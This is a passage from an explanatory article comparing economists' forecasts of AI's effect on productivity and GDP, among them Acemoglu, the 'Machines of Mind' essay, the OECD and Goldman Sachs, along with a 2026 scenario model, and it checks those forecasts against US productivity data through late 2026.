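Baily and colleagues worry about the opposite error, in which people benefit but GDP barely rises. They call this "silent productivity growth". Statisticians can easily count cars or tonnes of steel, but the output of cognitive work is harder to measure, so they sometimes assume that it rises and falls with the labour used. Under that method, measured productivity cannot grow. If an office of 100 people uses AI to handle 20% more cases, its recorded output stays the same, and if it instead handles the same number of cases with fewer people, its recorded output falls.

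They give economics as an example. AI lets economists write more and analyse more deeply, and readers may make better decisions as a result, but the improvement would not appear directly in GDP. The same applies to much of what people do with AI at home, such as planning a trip or helping a child with homework. Korinek and colleagues leave household use out of their scenarios for this reason.

Acemoglu's bad tasks and these unmeasured gains can both exist, since they concern different products. Neither side has estimated the total, so it is unclear whether GDP will overstate or understate what AI does for people. Unmeasured gains are also a risky defence for an optimistic forecast, because they could excuse almost any disappointing figure. Statisticians probably missed some of the benefits of search engines and word processors too, so unmeasured output can explain weak productivity growth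 in the AI years only if AI has made the omission larger than before.

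## How the forecasts were received and what the record shows

Economists usually compare AI forecasts by the extra growth each implies per year, but they have derived different figures from "Machines of Mind". Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, drew on it for an assumption of 1.5 percentage points. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) put its forecast at 2.8 points. Korinek, who co-wrote the paper, now groups it with forecasts of about 1.5.

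### How one essay became several growth rates

The essay describes two channels through which AI could raise productivity, shows two optimistic projections on its chart, and gives a timescale of "a decade or two". The yearly figure therefore depends on which channel, projection and timescale a reader uses.

| Reading of the essay | Extra productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| The text's example of faster innovation, alone | 0.4 points |
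| 18% spread over twenty years | 0.8 points |
| 18% spread over ten years ("Level") | 1.7 points |
| "Level+Growth", first ten years | 2.7 points |
| "Level+Growth", average over twenty years | 1.8 points |

Cunningham treats the chart's "Level+Growth" line as the essay's main finding. His figure of 2.8 percentage points a year is probably 18% divided by ten, plus the chart's extra point of growth, without compounding. That is a reasonable summary of the line, but the same column of his survey lists Acemoglu at 0.07, which makes the gap look 40-fold. The 2.8 is for labour productivity and includes faster innovation, while the 0.07 is for total factor productivity and excludes innovation. Adjusting for both differences reduces the ratio to about 15.

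The same difference between measures seems to affect the 2024 BIS paper by Aldasoro and colleagues. According to Cunningham, they based their figure of 1.5 points a year on the essay and on Goldman Sachs. They applied it directly to TFP for ten years, and their model then added the effects of new investment and of cheaper inputs bought from other industries. GDP ended up almost 30% above its path without AI. But Goldman's 1.5 points and the essay's 18% are gains in output per hour, which would normally include the extra investment already. If they do, the BIS model counts that investment twice. Growth of 1.5% a year for ten years compounds to 16%, and multiplying that by 1.75, as for Acemoglu's TFP gain, gives 28%, close to the model's result.

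In their September 2026 paper, Korinek and colleagues put the essay alongside Goldman's 1.5 points and describe estimates by McKinsey, Aghion and Bunel, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model as comparable. That overstates the similarity for some of them, since Cunningham lists McKinsey's 2023 estimate at 0.1 to 0.6 points and Penn Wharton's at 0.15, a tenth of Goldman's. The fairest reading of the essay itself seems to be 1.5 to 1.7 points, because the 18% is the only gain on the chart that Baily and colleagues calculate.

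### Estimates in the middle

Cunningham's survey covers fourteen forecasts, from Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year to 30 points in a model from the research group Epoch. Several later forecasts fall between Acemoglu's and the essay's. In 2024, Filippucci, Gal and Schief at the OECD estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to US TFP growth over ten years, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. That adds up to about 4% to 9% for labour productivity, compared with Acemoglu's 1.16% and the essay's 18%.

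They assume that AI cuts the cost of a task by 30%, and they trace the gains through many industries. Each industry benefits from using AI itself and from cheaper supplies when other industries use it. A third effect reduces the total gain. If AI makes legal advice cheap but does little for elderly care, care takes up a growing share of spending, and the industries with large gains count for less.

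In April 2024, Tyler Cowen considered 0.71 points a year plausible. That is slightly above the OECD range for TFP and close to Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points.

Economists at the European Central Bank applied Acemoglu's method to the euro area, using their own ratings of almost 17,000 tasks. Cunningham reports that they found a productivity gain of 2.9% over ten years, more than four times Acemoglu's figure for the United States.

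### Three scenarios for 2030

The September 2026 paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in high expectations of AI. But the paper includes a scenario in which little happens, and readers can change the main inputs in an online version of the model. The results describe the economy at the start of 2030 relative to one without AI.

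| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task exposure | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption share | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Yearly GDP growth (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
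| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The model calculates the TFP gain much as the earlier forecasts did, by multiplying labour's share of income, task exposure, the adoption share and the gain on each task. It expresses the gain on each task as a logarithm, so a 35% gain enters as 0.30 and a 57% gain as 0.45.

- Modest: 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.0072, or about 0.7%.
- Substantial: 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.0324, or about 3.2%. The exact solution is 2.9%, and faster innovation brings it to 3.1%.

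The modest scenario's TFP gain is almost the same as Acemoglu's 0.66%, but it arrives by 2030 rather than about 2034. Korinek and colleagues say their substantial scenario corresponds to the optimists' forecasts of 2023. That scenario raises GDP by 8.3% between 2024 and 2030, which is about 1.3 extra percentage points of growth a year. The "Level" projection would give a gain of about 10% over the same six years.

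GDP rises much more than TFP because AI causes a wave of investment. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock ends up 13.8% larger. Capital's share of income rises from 40% to 44%, so at the average share of 42%, the extra capital adds 5.8% to GDP. Adding the 3.1% TFP gain and subtracting about half a point for higher unemployment gives 8.4%, close to the model's 8.3%.

This is more investment than Acemoglu's forecast includes. If capital grew only in step with output, a TFP gain of 3.1% would raise GDP by about 5%. The difference comes from automation, which makes up three-quarters of AI use in this scenario. Suppose a firm uses AI to replace $100 of wages with $64 of computing and other capital. The TFP gain is only the $36 saved. But the displaced employee can produce about $100 in another job, so GDP rises by about $100, of which $64 pays for the capital.

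Total labour income rises by 1.4% and capital income by 18.9%, so most people would gain much less than the 8.3% rise in GDP. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital grows more than five years of saving at historical rates would allow, because investors around the world pay for data centres and builders finish them in a year or two. If construction were slower, the same improvement in AI would raise GDP less by 2030.

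Korinek and colleagues write of their scenarios that "we attach no probabilities to them", and the substantial scenario's place in the middle does not make it the most likely one. They surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026, and running the median answers through the model gave a result close to that scenario. This is weak evidence of what will happen. Respondents disagreed widely, with about 30% expecting AI to save no time on tasks suited to it and 49% expecting it to cut the time by at least half.

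Comparing each scenario with current use is a better guide. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could help with 14% of the economy's work and that people used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. By 2030, that 1.4% would have to rise to 4% in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and 30% in the extreme one. The substantial scenario therefore requires almost ninefold growth in three and a half years.

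### What the economists say in 2026

Acemoglu has not changed his view much. In February 2026 he gave MIT Sloan Management Review a podcast interview, which the MIT Stone Center lists as *AI Is Not Improving Productivity* (2026). That title goes further than his forecast, which includes a small gain. In a 2024 commentary for Fortune, he wrote that AI could help doctors diagnose patients and adjust treatments, but only if models became much more reliable. Better reliability in work like this would be evidence that the figures in his formula are too low.

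Brynjolfsson thinks the gains have begun. Fortune (2026) quoted him in February as saying that US data for 2025 suggest a move from an investment phase into a "harvest phase", the second half of the J-curve, when earlier spending starts to show up as measurable output. He added that confirming a trend would take several more periods of sustained growth, and that political or monetary trouble could offset the gains. He also said that a small group of "power users" automate whole processes with AI agents, while many businesses still use AI minimally.

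According to Marketplace (2025), Brynjolfsson and the economist Robert Gordon bet $400 on how fast productivity will grow this decade. Brynjolfsson called it "more of a reputational bet".

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas take a position between Acemoglu and the technology executives who predict explosive growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities is already happening. But they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, because better AI takes a long and unpredictable time to raise GDP. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline.

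This forecast is cautious only compared with the ones they criticise, such as the 10% to 15% a year suggested by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Ten years of 4% to 5% growth would leave GDP 21% to 34% higher than 2% growth without AI, which is more than "Level" and about as much as "Level+Growth". If growth instead rose steadily from 2% to 4.5% over the decade, the gain would be about 13%, between Acemoglu's estimate and "Level". So if they disagree with the 2023 essay at all, they disagree mostly about how soon faster growth would start.

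### Productivity data up to late 2026

US productivity has been growing faster than it did before the pandemic. Marketplace reported that growth has averaged 1% to 1.5% a year since the early 2000s and was 2.7% in 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the latest yearly figure, for the twelve months to the third quarter of 2026.

Productivity grew faster in the third quarter than over the four quarters as a whole. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the bureau's annualised rate, which is how much productivity would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year. The actual rise in the quarter was about 0.9%. Since the total for the four quarters was 2.1%, productivity must have grown at an annual pace of only about 1.6% in the three quarters before. One strong quarter is weak evidence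 of a boom, and manufacturing productivity rose at a rate of just 0.3% in the same quarter.

The table compares these figures with the forecasts, adding each forecast's yearly gain to the essay's baseline of 1.5%. This calculation assumes that the gains arrive evenly, though none of the forecasters said they would.

| | Labour productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 1.5% |
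| Acemoglu | 1.6% |
| OECD estimate | 1.9% to 2.4% |
| Goldman Sachs | 3.0% |
| "Level" | 3.2% |
| "Level+Growth" | 4.2% |
| Recorded in 2024 | 2.7% |
| Recorded in the year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

The OECD's forecast appears to match the record best, but productivity can rise for reasons other than AI. In a November 2026 paper, Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve find that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far. They think the recent pickup mostly reflects factors that were at work before generative AI spread, though they consider it likely that AI will eventually have large and lasting effects on productivity.

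Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, found that a few industries accounted for most of the productivity improvement since late 2022. Productivity grew faster in industries that used more AI, but this explained little of the overall change. In March 2026, Goldman Sachs, whose 2023 forecast Baily and colleagues had called reasonable, reported no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, though it found gains of about 30% in two specific uses, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*. This does not contradict Goldman's forecast, because it expected the extra 1.5 points a year only after most businesses had adopted AI.

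The best sign for the optimists is in the information sector, which includes software companies. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that productivity there has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. Programmers were among the first to use AI heavily, so gains should appear there first. But some of the growth may come from selling AI rather than using it. Carollo and colleagues note that companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. A boom in one sector also adds little to overall productivity growth. If a sector makes up 5% of the economy and its productivity growth rises by 6 percentage points, overall productivity growth rises by 0.3 points.

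Nicholas Bloom and colleagues also found little effect so far in a survey of 6,000 executives, summarised by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026). About 70% of firms used AI, but executives reported little impact on productivity or employment over the previous three years. They used AI themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week, but expected it to double productivity growth over the next three years.

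The record so far fits poorly with the faster version of the 2023 essay's forecast. If the 18% gain arrived evenly over ten years, productivity would now be about 6% above the baseline. Even if productivity had grown at 2024's rate of 2.7% ever since the essay appeared, and AI had caused all growth above 1.5%, the gain from AI would be only about 4%. The Federal Reserve papers suggest that AI's actual contribution is much smaller.

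The gain could still reach 18% by 2033, but if AI's contribution so far is close to zero, this would take about 2.6 extra points of growth a year. Total productivity growth would then be about 4.1% a year, faster than the United States managed even in the decades after the Second World War. The essay also allows for the gain to take two decades, which would require one extra point a year from now on. The data do not rule that out.

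Acemoglu's forecast fits the finding of a small effect, but aggregate data can hardly confirm it. It implies about 0.1 extra points of labour productivity growth a year, and actual growth differed by 0.6 points between 2024 and the latest twelve months. His ten-year total could also turn out too low, even though the effect is still small. Korinek and colleagues' formula, with their mid-2026 inputs, gives a TFP gain of 0.25% to 0.38% since 2024, around half of the 0.66% Acemoglu expects in ten years. This estimate is based on surveys and trials, and also partly on judgement, since they set adoption at 10% to reflect that firms using AI do so on only some of their work. If the estimate is roughly right and adoption keeps growing, the gain will pass 0.66% well before 2034.
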